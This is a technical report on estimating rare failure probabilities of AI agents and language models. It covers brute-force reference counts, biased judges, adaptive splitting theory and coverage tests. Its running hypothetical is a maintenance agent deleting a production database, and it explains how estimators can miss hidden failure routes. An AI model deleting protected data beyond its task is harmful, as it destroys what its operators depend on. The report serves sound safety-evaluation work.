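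Ordered Sequence events are closer to this pattern. An agent that must obtain elevated permissions before it can issue a destructive command resembles a model that must write "the" and "was" before "connect". But in the token version, the evaluator knows the required steps in advance and can build a search signal that rewards exactly those steps. With real failures, the evaluator may have listed the wrong steps or missed some.

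Evaluators can deliberately reproduce this mistake by defining the event as the appearance of either of two tokens and building an altered model that favours only one of them. The other token becomes a hidden route to the event. The first-hit identity still gives the reference value if the evaluator adds the two tokens' probabilities at each position until either token appears. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment like this, training an altered GPT-2 Small to produce "connect" and testing it on events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternative tokens. They describe the result as preliminary, and it involved only a handful of events.

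The identity could also be used for agents, since it applies to any action whose probability the evaluator can calculate from the model, such as an exact command that deletes a particular directory. Each time the agent is about to act, the evaluator would multiply the probabilities of the command's tokens, then add up these products until the command first appears. The probabilities would account for the environment's responses and the agent's earlier reasoning, since both are part of the text before the command. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities and covers only the spellings on the evaluator's list. An agent can delete a directory in many other ways, including with scripts it writes itself, so the result would be a precise reference for one command but only a lower bound on the probability of deletion in general.

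Yang and colleagues describe constructing events that are "simultaneously realistic, rare, and verifiable" as a research topic of its own. Their third family of events, text that a profanity classifier scores above a threshold, is a little closer to a realistic failure. The probability of such an event can't be calculated from the probability of a last token, so they had to count how often the event occurred. Their rarest event of this kind for GPT-2 Small has a probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵.

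## Measuring a reference rate by brute force on small agent tasks

No formula gives the probability of most agent failures, because they are neither a planted draw nor the appearance of a particular token. If the failure is only moderately rare and each run takes little compute, the evaluator can measure a reference value by counting. They build a small task on which the agent fails perhaps once in a few hundred runs, run it tens of thousands of times, and check whether an estimator gives the same rate from a few hundred runs. This is a harder test than the ten-step chain because a real language model chooses the actions, but the reference value now has errors of its own.

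### Designing the count

The task should be short, cheap to run and easy to reset. For the maintenance agent, the evaluator could use a container, an isolated computing environment that software can create and discard in seconds. The container's disk is almost full, and the agent has ten actions to free space. The disk holds old logs that the agent can safely delete and a production database that it must leave alone. Every run gets a fresh copy of the container. If runs shared one, a log deleted in one run would be missing from the next, which would violate the error formulas' assumption that runs are independent.

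The evaluator then defines the failure, ideally as something a program can check, such as "the database file at the end of the run differs from the one at the start." A definition such as "the agent damages the database" is ambiguous if the agent renames the file, or deletes it and restores it from a backup. The definition also has to cover crashes. If deleting the database sometimes crashes the software that records the run, dropping crashed runs would also drop failures. If 1% of 34,000 runs crash, that is 340 runs, more than three times the number of failures expected at p = 0.003. It is safer to run the check from outside the container, on whatever the run leaves behind.

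The target rate depends on how many runs the estimator will get. Wu and Hilton's rule requires p to be below 1/n for n permitted runs, so at p = 0.003 an estimator can use at most about 300 runs. That limit should include any runs used to tune a progress score or build an altered agent. A reference with a 10% error needs about 100/p runs, at least 100 times as many as one test of an estimator. However, the evaluator only has to measure the reference once and can then test any number of estimators against it.

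To reach the target rate, the evaluator can change the wording of the request or the number of safe files until a pilot of 2,000 runs shows about six failures. For a 10% error at p = 0.003, the formula for naive Monte Carlo gives

n = (1 − p)/(p × 0.1²) = 0.997/(0.003 × 0.01) ≈ 33,200.

Rounding up to 34,000 runs leaves a small margin and produces 102 failures on average. At ten cents a run, this costs $3,400. With 100 containers running in parallel and two minutes per run, it takes a little over 11 hours. At p = 10⁻⁴, the cost rises to $100,000.

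The evaluator should also decide before starting when to stop. Stopping after a set number of runs is simplest, but stopping after a set number of failures, r, suits a task whose rate is uncertain, because the relative error is then about 1/√r whatever p turns out to be. If the last of the r failures comes on run T, the fraction r/T is slightly too high on average, since the count always ends on a failure. The formula (r − 1)/(T − 1) removes this bias. The correction is only about 1% with 100 failures, but at p = 0.003, an evaluator who stops at the first failure and reports 1/T would report 0.017 on average, nearly six times the true rate. When runs go in parallel, failing runs may finish sooner than safe ones, so the evaluator should number runs at launch and wait for every run up to T to finish.

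The reference rate needs its own confidence interval. With 102 failures in 34,000 runs, the measured rate is 0.0030, and the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval from 0.00245 to 0.00364. That is precise enough to detect an estimator that is wrong by a factor of two, but not one that is 10% too low. Detecting a 5% bias would require a relative standard error of about 2.5% in the reference rate, which takes 1,600 failures, or more than half a million runs at this failure rate.

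### When the judge makes more errors than the agent

No simple program can decide whether an email misled a customer, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Suppose this judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1 safe run in 1,000. At p = 0.003, it would flag about 92 real failures and 34 safe runs in the reference count, so more than a quarter of its flags would be false alarms. At p = 10⁻⁴, it would flag about 3 real failures and 34 safe runs in the same number of runs.

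The reference and the estimator can disagree even when they use the same judge, because small importance-sampled batches often miss the judge's false alarms. If the sampler draws runs from an agent altered to delete databases more often, real failures become common, but false alarms on ordinary, safe runs remain rare. Suppose real failures and false alarms each have a probability of 0.001 under the original agent. The reference count gives about 0.002, but most small batches from the importance sampler contain no false alarm and give about 0.001. The evaluator would then blame the sampler for a gap caused by the judge's mistakes.

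A person can remove the false alarms by reading all 126 flagged runs, but missed failures are harder to find. In the example with p = 0.003, about ten of them are among the nearly 33,900 unflagged runs, and reading 1,000 of those at random would find 0.3 on average. It is better to start with a broad filter, such as every run in which the agent opened the database's directory, and read all the runs it catches.

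Results on language models show how much can depend on the judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used a fine-tuned judge to score the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most probable token, 1.6% of the questions drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% had drawn at least one. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were safe.

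This judge was probably more accurate than that, at least on some models. Olmo-3-7B gave a flagged answer to only 17.9% of the questions, so if false alarms were equally likely on every question, the judge's false alarm rate for that model could not be much above 1 in 50,000. The rate may be higher on models that refuse less clearly, and the researchers list the judge's errors as a limitation of their estimates.

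### Selection, repeated tasks and drift

A reference rate can also be wrong if the evaluator uses the same runs to choose an event and to measure it. Suppose an evaluator drafts 50 tasks, runs each 1,000 times and keeps those with at most one failure as the rare-failure tasks. If every task has a true failure probability of 0.003, about ten will pass by luck. Their average measured rate will be about 0.00075, a quarter of the true rate, so an estimator that returns the true rate for every task will appear to overestimate fourfold. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing tasks from pilot runs, discarding those runs and measuring the rates on new ones.

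Wu and Hilton chose their test tokens using the same data that supplied the reference probabilities. For each combination of model and input type, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, then picked 256 tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the top of that range occurred about 43,000 times, so selection hardly affects the accuracy of its reference value. A token at the bottom occurred only about five times. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of occurring at least five times, which would make it eligible with a reference value more than twice its true probability. The noise affects every estimator tested, so it probably did not change which one did best.

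Leaving out events with a count of zero causes a similar problem. *Estimating Tail Risks* excludes questions from its comparison if none of the 10,000 reference answers was harmful. A question with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, so a perfect importance sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low. It would be better to keep the questions with zero counts and check whether each estimate falls below the upper limit for a zero count, which is 3 × 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 answers.

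When p covers a distribution of tasks, the evaluator should draw a new task for every run. Suppose they instead draw 340 tasks and run each 100 times. If 1% of tasks cause all the failures, and the agent fails 30% of the time on those, p is 0.003. The sample contains only 3.4 of those tasks on average, so the relative error is at least 54%. With a new task for each of the 34,000 runs, it would be about 10%.

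*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of clustering in school mathematics problems. It tested three models on problems made from templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. In one template about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from problems where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, one of 31 possible values.

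The reference and the test must also use the same agent and environment, which is hard to ensure when a company serves the model. The company may change the model, or a filter in front of it, without changing the model's name. When Eshra and colleagues sent random prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Their estimates therefore describe the model and the filter together, and a new filter would change the probability even if the model stayed the same.

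Changes in wording can matter even more. *Estimating Tail Risks* used another model to rewrite each of 309 harmful questions 25 times without trying to make them more provocative. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite. Evaluators should therefore store the complete text the agent receives, including tool descriptions and automatically inserted text such as the date.

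To check for drift, the evaluator can do half of the reference runs before testing the estimators and half afterwards. Each half of the 34,000 runs should contain about 51 failures, and the difference between the halves has a standard deviation of about 10. A difference of more than 20 suggests that something has changed, but smaller changes will usually go unnoticed.

### Milestones and expert guidance against true solve rates

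Rare successes raise the same problem as rare failures when evaluators test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that Phuong and colleagues had proposed for such cases. The milestone method combines the agent's success rates on each milestone of a task. In the expert best-of-N method, a human expert guides the agent by choosing among N proposals, and a re-weighting factor discounts the result to account for this help.

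Højmark and colleagues found that both methods had lower variance than naive Monte Carlo but were biased. The milestone method underestimated the true solve rate on many realistic tasks, and they attribute this to its restrictive assumptions. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and more severely, because of a flaw in the re-weighting factor. The low variance makes such errors easy to miss, since repeating the procedure gives nearly the same wrong estimate each time.

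Multiplying milestone rates can underestimate the true solve rate because the product leaves out runs that solve the task but skip a milestone.

Successes at different milestones may also be positively correlated. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable, fixed for the whole campaign of attempts, determines whether every attempt succeeds. Suppose the variable is favourable 1% of the time and the task has two milestones. An evaluator who tests each milestone separately finds a 1% success rate at both and multiplies them to get 0.01%. The true probability of completing the task is 1%, because an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second. Multilevel splitting would estimate this correctly if the checkpoints preserved the hidden variable, since every copy made at the first milestone would come from a favourable run.

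A simple model shows how the discount for expert help can fail. Suppose a fraction q of the agent's proposals at each step are good, any good proposal keeps the task on track, and the expert always recognises one. The agent alone gets through a step with probability q. With N proposals to choose from, the expert finds a good one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If the evaluator discounts each choice by a factor of N, the estimate for the step is

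[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]/N,

which is never more than q and is close to it only when good proposals are very rare. With q = 0.5 and N = 4, the estimate is 0.234 instead of 0.5. Over ten steps this compounds to 5 × 10⁻⁷, when the true probability is about 1 in 1,000. The discount assumes in effect that only one of the N proposals could have worked.

These experiments used agents from 2024, but more capable agents will not remove biases that come from the estimators' assumptions. Better agents may make the milestone method worse if they find more routes that the evaluator did not list.

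### Brute-force checks on language models

Comparisons on language models have covered rarer events, because a single response costs much less than an agent's run. None of the language-model comparisons in the table involves tools or multi-step tasks.

| Work | Event | Smallest reference rate | Reference sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen token is the model's top prediction on a random input | About 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion inputs per model and input type | Importance sampling came closest, and all four methods beat naive sampling |
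| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | A harmful answer to a given question | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 answers per question | Most estimates from 1,000 importance samples were close to the reference |
| Kim and colleagues | A majority vote among several answers to a mathematics problem is wrong | About 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 billion draws from stored answers | In the reported settings, at least 98 of 100 intervals contained the reference |

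Wu and Hilton could draw billions of samples because their models had only one, two or four layers and each sample needed a single prediction. They developed their methods on four types of input and tested the finished methods on four others, with similar results. Testing on separate inputs guards against tuning an estimator until it matches the reference, and evaluators of agents could do the same by holding back some of their tasks. The Alignment Research Center, where the two did the work, notes a further limit of single-token events in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*: a filter could just block a dangerous token.

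The agreement in *Estimating Tail Risks* comes mostly from the less safe models. Excluding questions with no harmful answers keeps 99.5% of the 313 questions for Llama-3.2-1B, but only about 85 questions for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B. Many of the remaining reference values are imprecise. A single harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, which spans a factor of more than 200. The researchers acknowledge that their reference is less reliable for the rarest events, and that they chose prompts on which harmful answers were common enough to count. Their results are good evidence that importance sampling works at rates around 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence that it works at 1 in 10,000.

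Kim and colleagues wanted to measure failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000, but their smallest non-zero rate is 17 times higher. Instead of generating a new answer for every sample, they stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew from those at random. A billion draws remove nearly all the noise from the drawing, but they measure the failure rate of the stored answers, which can differ from the model's. The estimators under test drew from the same store, so the comparison is a fair test of the estimators but weaker evidence about the models.

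Reusing stored answers can greatly raise the measured failure rate. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 20% of the time. A majority vote among 16 new answers, with ties counting as failures, is wrong 0.7% of the time. If the 16 votes are instead drawn with replacement from a store of 16 answers, the vote is wrong 4.2% of the time on average, because some stores happen to contain too many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used a store of 16 answers and votes of up to 16 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although most of the model's failures at that setting came from problems it consistently got wrong.

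Reusing stored answers also makes the upper limit on the failure rate too low for combinations of model and template with no observed failures. Kim and colleagues give a limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ in these cases, which assumes a million independent votes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 32 stored answers to each of about 100,000 problems make at most 400,000 separate votes of eight answers. That many votes would support a limit of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is above 1 in 100,000.

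Brute-force counts are especially valuable for checking methods that extrapolate. An evaluator can blend the next-token scores of the original agent with those of a less safe version, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original agent. This goes wrong if the two versions fail in different ways. Suppose the original agent deletes the database with a direct command in 1 run in 10,000 and with a badly written clean-up script in 1 run in 2,000, while the less safe version uses only the direct command. The extrapolated estimate would be about 10⁻⁴, but the true probability is 6 × 10⁻⁴. In 34,000 runs of the original agent, the evaluator would see about 20 failures instead of the three or four expected from the estimate.

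## What theory guarantees about confidence bounds from adaptive splitting

The error of adaptive splitting has an exact formula under two assumptions. Every replacement particle must be an independent draw from the distribution of runs that pass the current level, and scores must be continuous, so that two runs never tie. Agents usually satisfy neither assumption. The idealised case is still useful because it shows how narrow an interval splitting can justify, and because some of its guarantees still hold when the assumptions fail.

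### The Poisson law

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, analysed the version that discards one particle at a time. Let J be the number of discards before every remaining particle has failed. They proved that J has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events, with mean N ln(1/p).

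1. Let S(y) be the probability that a run's highest score exceeds y. Give each run the number −ln S(y), where y is its own highest score. If the score is continuous, this number has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the environment. A run fails when its number exceeds ln(1/p).
2. The algorithm discards the particle with the smallest number. The smallest of N independent exponential numbers is itself exponential, with mean 1/N.
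3. The exponential distribution has no memory. Among runs that pass the current level, the distance by which they pass it is again exponential with mean 1. The next discard therefore raises the level by another independent amount that averages 1/N.
4. J counts how many of these small rises fit into a total distance of ln(1/p), and such a count is Poisson.

Each discard multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so the final estimate after J discards is p̂ = (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. If J is Poisson with mean λ, the average of aᴶ is e^(λ(a − 1)) for any number a. Setting a = 1 − 1/N and λ = N ln(1/p) gives e^(−ln(1/p)) = p, so the estimate is unbiased. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives the average of p̂², and subtracting p² gives the variance, p²(p^(−1/N) − 1).

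For an environment with a continuous score and the same failure probability as the ten-step chain, p = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, ln(1/p) is 12.76. With 1,000 particles, J has a mean of 12,764 and a standard deviation of 113, and the relative error of the estimate is 11.3%.

### The interval

When N is large, ln p̂ is close to −J/N, and a Poisson variable with a mean in the thousands is close to normal. So ln p̂ is roughly normal around ln p, with variance ln(1/p)/N. This gives the 95% interval

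p̂ × exp(±1.96 × √(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

For p̂ = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000 particles, the exponent is ±0.221, so the interval runs from 2.29 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.57 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 1.25 either way. The full formula in the paper also has terms of order 1/N, which change these limits by about 0.2%. With 100 particles, the interval extends a factor of 2.0 either way. Rarity matters much less than the number of particles. At p = 10⁻⁹, 1,000 particles still give a factor of 1.33.

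A safety claim needs only an upper bound, which the Poisson distribution gives without a normal approximation. Suppose the algorithm stops after 12,758 discards, for an estimate of 2.86 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest Poisson mean that would produce at least that many discards 5% of the time is about 12,573, so the 95% upper bound on p is e^(−12.573), or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Guyader and colleagues tested the theory on a detector that looks for hidden watermarks in digital files, where a formula gives the exact false alarm probability, 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. They ran the algorithm 100 times at each of several particle counts, and the spread of the estimates matched the theory with as few as ten particles. The match was close even though they had to approximate the independent draws that the theory assumes. They attribute this to an "extremely regular situation" and acknowledge that other problems will not behave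 as well.

### Limit theorems and the best possible variance

For large N, the variance formula simplifies to p² ln(1/p)/N. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, describe this as the best asymptotic variance that splitting can achieve. Fixed levels illustrate why. If m levels each have passing probability p^(1/m) and their estimates are independent, the squared relative error is m(p^(−1/m) − 1)/N, which falls towards ln(1/p)/N as m grows. At p = 10⁻⁶, six levels give 54/N, while the limit is 13.8/N. An evaluator who sees a splitting interval much narrower than the idealised one should suspect a mistake in the calculation.

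Discarding one particle at a time is slow because each replacement must finish before the next discard. If a branch takes two minutes, 12,764 of them take nearly 18 days. Discarding 100 of 1,000 particles at once needs about 121 rounds, or four hours if the branches in each round run in parallel. The estimate stays unbiased. According to a formula that Guyader and colleagues quote from earlier work, the variance rises by only about 5%, compared with 44% when discarding half the particles, and it nearly quadruples when discarding 90%.

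Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, proved that if the number of particles discarded at each step stays fixed while the total number N grows, the estimate becomes normally distributed with variance p² ln(1/p)/N, regardless of the number discarded. They warn that the speed of convergence is unknown and may depend on p and on the number discarded. The symmetric interval suggested by this theorem can also have a negative lower limit when N is small, as it does at p̂ = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ with fewer than 50 particles. The interval for ln p̂ avoids this problem.

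### When copies share ancestors

On a real agent, the algorithm can't independently sample a new run that passes the current level, so each copy shares the history of the surviving run it came from, up to the point where that run passed the level.

In some environments this makes no difference. Bréhier and colleagues point out that restarting gives an exact conditional draw when the state is a single number that changes continuously, since every run is at the same point when it reaches a level. The plain ten-step chain also has this property, but agents generally don't.

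Unbiasedness survives. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* contains a proof that the average estimate equals p for any number of particles, any minimum number of discards and any progress score. For an agent, its conditions amount to the following:

- What happens next depends only on the saved state. The checkpoint must therefore include anything that can affect the rest of the run, even background processes.
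- The score at each moment depends only on the run so far.
- A copy restarts from the first moment when the survivor's score was strictly above the current level.
- The algorithm discards every particle at or below the level and multiplies by the fraction that remains.
- Every failure scores above the last level.

Evaluators could easily violate the condition about the score. If a language model scores every step after reading the finished transcript, it may mark step 5 as dangerous because the agent deleted the database at step 20. A copy restarted from step 5 is no more likely than usual to delete anything, but the algorithm treats it as a run that has already passed a dangerous level. The judge should be given only the text up to the step it is scoring. Judges can also give different scores to the same text, so the program should save each score with its checkpoint and reuse it after copying.

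Large-sample normality also still holds, at least for a broad class of Markov processes. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) proves that the estimate converges to p and becomes normally distributed as N grows. The Poisson law and the interval based on it no longer hold.

In the chain with 1% reckless runs, the failure probability is 1.26 × 10⁻⁵, and the idealised formula gives a relative error of 10.6% for 1,000 particles. But only about ten of the 1,000 starting runs are reckless, give or take three, and reckless runs cause 78% of failures. That variation alone produces a relative error of 24%, and splitting can't reduce it because each copy inherits its ancestor's trait. The idealised 95% interval would contain the true probability about 60% of the time at best.

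### When scores tie

Ties are common when an agent's score takes only a few values, but they also occur with a continuous score, because an agent acts in discrete steps. If a survivor's first step above the level is also its highest point, a copy that restarts from that step and never climbs further will have the same highest score. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* describes this mechanism and notes that it occurs in practice over many iterations.

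Mishandling ties can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose a program runs the plain ten-step chain with 1,000 particles, discards tied particles one at a time and reports (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. About 800 of the starting runs never get past state 1. Discarding them one by one multiplies the estimate by 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 0.45, instead of the correct 0.2. The same error recurs at each state, and the final estimate is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, some 380 times the true probability.

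Discarding all tied particles together removes the bias but raises the variance, because it uses fewer, larger steps. On the plain chain, every copy starts a level from the same state, so the levels are independent and their squared relative errors add. The table compares three scores for p = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000. The last column shows roughly how often the idealised interval, a factor of 1.25 either way, would contain the true value.

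| Progress score | Relative error | Width of a correct 95% interval | Coverage of the idealised interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, with independent replacements | 11% | Factor of 1.25 | 95% |
| The chain's counter | 17% | Factor of 1.4 | 81% |
| The counter in steps of three | 39% | Factor of 2.1 | 43% |

Bréhier and colleagues show that the score has to be continuous only below the failure threshold, so all failing runs can share one top score.

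With few particles, the algorithm often ends with every particle tied short of failure and an estimate of zero. With the score in steps of three and 50 particles, this happens in about 73% of runs. The theorem proves that the estimate is correct on average when these zeros are included. An evaluator who treats them as crashes and reruns the algorithm until the estimate is positive will, in this example, report 3.7 times the true probability on average.

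### When the score is a poor guide

A bad progress score leaves the estimate unbiased but can make its variance very large. In the ten-step chain, for example, 10⁻⁵ of runs take the hidden route at the first action, without any earlier sign in the counter. With 1,000 particles, the relative error is at least 780%, while the idealised formula gives 10.6%.

The central limit theorem still holds in this environment, but it is useless at this sample size because the estimate's distribution can't be close to normal until several starting runs usually take the hidden route. With a million particles, about ten would, and the relative error would fall to about 25%. An evaluator who doesn't know the hidden route exists can't tell how many particles are enough.

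### When the levels come from the same data

Adaptive splitting uses the same particles to choose a level and to estimate the probability of passing it. When N is large, this double use reduces precision very little, although analysts usually avoid it because it makes results look more precise than they are. If the particles happen to score higher than usual, a fixed level lets too many of them pass, so the estimate is too high. An adaptive level rises with the particles, so the algorithm reaches failure in fewer rounds, and the estimate is too high by about the same amount.

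*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) proves that for large N, adaptive splitting is as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels. The theorem requires the score to have a continuous, positive density at each level. A score that takes only five values has no density, so for most agents the theorem suggests this precision but doesn't guarantee it. Unbiasedness doesn't require this condition.

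All of these results require the score to stay fixed during the run. If an evaluator looks at the particles halfway through, notices that several have found a password file, and adds points for that, the theorems no longer apply. An evaluator can use pilot runs to look for a better score, as long as they then fix it and start again with new particles.

### When Markov chain steps replace reruns

In some problems the model responds deterministically, so rerunning it on the same prompt produces nothing new. Eshra and colleagues instead change the surviving prompts at random. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reaches a target distribution through many small steps.

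The changed prompt becomes an independent draw only after infinitely many steps. Bréhier and colleagues note that using a finite number introduces a bias and correlations between particles, both of which shrink as the number of steps grows. Cérou and Guyader's large-sample theorem covers this finite-step version. When the algorithm rejects a change, a copy stays identical to its parent and the two tie exactly. Cérou and Guyader break these ties by giving each particle a random number.

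Guyader and colleagues used 20 steps per replacement. They note that the algorithm accepts nearly all small changes, but these move away from the starting point slowly, and it rejects most large ones. Their rule of thumb is to reduce the step size by about 10% when the algorithm accepts fewer than 20% of changes. At p = 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles, 20 steps for each of 12,764 replacements comes to about 255,000 model evaluations. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 27 million to match the error that splitting has in the ideal case. Stopping at two steps would cut the compute by 90%, but many particles would be near-duplicates, and the interval formula would still treat them as independent.

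### Estimating the variance from a single run

The idealised interval uses only p̂ and N, so it ignores everything else that happened during the run. Examining the particles' family trees is better, because if hundreds of final particles descend from two starting runs, the estimate depends heavily on those two runs.

Du and Guyader (2019), in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, study an estimator of this kind, which Lee and Whiteley had proposed for methods whose settings are fixed in advance. For a failure probability, it reduces to a short formula. For each starting run a, let s(a) be the share of the final failing particles that descend from it, and let m be the number of times the algorithm redrew its particles. The estimated squared relative error is

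1 − (N/(N − 1))^(m + 1) × (1 − Σ s(a)²).

The maintenance agent example had four fixed levels and 1,000 runs at each, of which 50, 30, 40 and 10 passed. The algorithm redrew its particles three times. Suppose that of the ten failures, three share one starting run, two share another, and the other five come from five different ones. Then Σ s(a)² is (9 + 4 + 5)/100 = 0.18. The formula gives 1 − 1.004 × 0.82 = 0.177, and its square root is a relative error of 42%. Treating the levels as independent also gives 42%, so this family tree gives no sign that assuming independence understates the error.

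Du and Guyader proved that the estimator still converges to the right variance for a class of methods that tune themselves during the run, but adaptive splitting isn't in that class. Their proof requires every particle to have a positive chance of being copied, whereas splitting never copies particles below the level. It also requires the algorithm's behaviour to change smoothly with its settings, and a cut-off at a level is a sudden jump. They write that they "expect" the estimator to work for adaptive splitting too, but that the case needs its own analysis. The formula also assumes that the algorithm redraws all N particles at every level, so versions that keep the survivors and replace only the discarded particles need a different correction.

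Family trees also become less informative after many levels, because all the final particles may descend from a single starting run. Then Σ s(a)² is 1 and the formula gives a relative error of exactly 100%, whatever the true error is. The formula can never give more than 100%, even though the true relative error in the hidden-route chain is 780%. Du and Guyader discuss a truncated version, proposed by Olsson and Douc, that addresses this loss of ancestral lines. It can't help with starting runs that never took the hidden route, because they leave no trace in the tree.

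### An unbiased estimate without a valid interval

An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average, but this does not guarantee that its 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of attempts. In the hidden-route chain with 1,000 particles, the estimate is unbiased, but the idealised interval almost always excludes the true value. Its upper limit is far too low in the 99% of attempts that miss the route, and its lower limit is far too high in the rest.

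Changing the formula for the bound can't fix this. Suppose the hidden route had probability 10⁻³. Then 37% of attempts with 1,000 starting runs would miss it, and their data would be indistinguishable from data from the plain chain. A 95% upper bound may fall below the true probability in at most 5% of attempts, so it would have to exceed 10⁻³ in at least 86% of the attempts that miss the route. It would therefore also exceed 10⁻³ in at least 86% of attempts on the plain chain, where the true probability is 350 times smaller. An upper bound close to the splitting estimate is valid only if the evaluator can rule out hidden routes like this one, and a single attempt can't provide the evidence to do that.

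## Repeating the estimator to measure its error and coverage

No theorem guarantees the coverage of a splitting interval when the progress score may miss a route to failure. On a validation case, however, the evaluator can measure coverage by running the whole estimator many times with fresh randomness and counting how many intervals contain the reference value. These runs also test the implementation, including how it handles ties, crashes and stopping.

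### The coverage experiment

1. Choose a validation case with reference value p, and fix whatever the evaluator would fix in a real assessment: the progress score, the number of particles, and the formula for the interval.
2. Run the complete estimator R times with a new seed each time, and record each estimate and both ends of its interval.
3. Count the intervals that contain p. Their share is the measured coverage.
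4. Count the misses on each side separately: intervals that lie entirely below p, and intervals that lie entirely above it.
5. Compare the average estimate with p, and record the typical width of the intervals.

An interval that lies entirely below the true failure rate p makes the agent look safer than it is, so those misses matter most in a safety assessment. A two-sided 95% interval should miss about 2.5% of the time on each side. If 400 repeats produce 20 misses, all below p, the overall coverage is exactly 95%, but the upper limit fails 5% of the time, twice as often as it should. Width also matters, because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains p but gives no information about it.

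The precision of the measured coverage depends on the number of repeats, R. If the true coverage is c, the standard error is √(c(1 − c)/R). With c = 0.95 and R = 400, that is 1.1 percentage points, so the measured coverage will usually be within about 2 points of the true value. With 50 repeats the standard error is 3.1 points, which is too large to tell 95% from 92% but small enough to detect serious failures. Seven or more misses in 50 repeats have about a 1% chance if the coverage is 95% and a 90% chance if it is 80%.

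Each repeat should redo every random step that a real assessment would include. If the estimator trains an altered agent for importance sampling, 400 batches from one altered agent measure only the sampling error, not how often training produces an altered agent that misses a class of failures. If retraining 400 times is impractical, the evaluator could train ten altered agents and draw 40 batches from each, though estimates from the same agent will tend to have correlated errors.

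Repeated runs of the estimator must not change anything that defines p. RARETRAP, a method by Eshra and colleagues, turns random numbers into prompts through a set of matrices that are drawn at random once and then kept. New matrices would produce a different distribution of prompts, and therefore a different p. A coverage test of RARETRAP should redraw the samples but keep the same matrices.

The repeats should also use the same stopping rule as the real evaluation. An evaluator who checks the interval after every batch and stops once it looks narrow enough gives the interval extra chances to miss the true failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which estimates failure rates of ordinary programs, doesn't count a point estimate or large-sample interval from a rare-event method as a certificate until the evaluator pairs it with a bound that holds for finite samples and at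 every stopping time.

Some repeats will give an estimate of zero. Many interval formulas then produce an interval of zero width, because identical observations have no spread. The evaluator should count such a repeat as a miss, with the interval below p. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a study of comparing language models with less feedback, simulated several kinds of interval, including two (a bounded-range interval and an empirical Bernstein interval) that keep some width even when every observed difference is zero.

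If p comes from a brute-force count, the error in that count shifts the measured error of every repeat in the same direction. Suppose the estimator has a relative error of 17% and correct 95% intervals, but the reference value is 10% off. The measured coverage will be about 91%, and more repeats won't raise it to 95%.

### Fixed levels on the ten-step chain

In the plain ten-step chain, the exact failure probability is 2.86 × 10⁻⁶. Take states 2 to 10 as nine levels and use 1,000 runs at each, or 9,000 runs in total. The levels are independent on this chain, so their squared relative errors add. A level with passing probability f contributes (1 − f)/(1,000 × f). For the step from state i to state i + 1,

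(1 − f)/f = 3 + 3/(4ⁱ − 1).

The sum over i = 1 to 9 is 28.3, so the squared relative error is 0.0283 and the relative error is 17%. Naive Monte Carlo would need 1/(0.0283 × 2.86 × 10⁻⁶), or about 12 million runs, for the same precision.

The interval comes from the measured fractions f̂:

p̂ × exp(±1.96 × √(Σ (1 − f̂)/(1,000 × f̂))).

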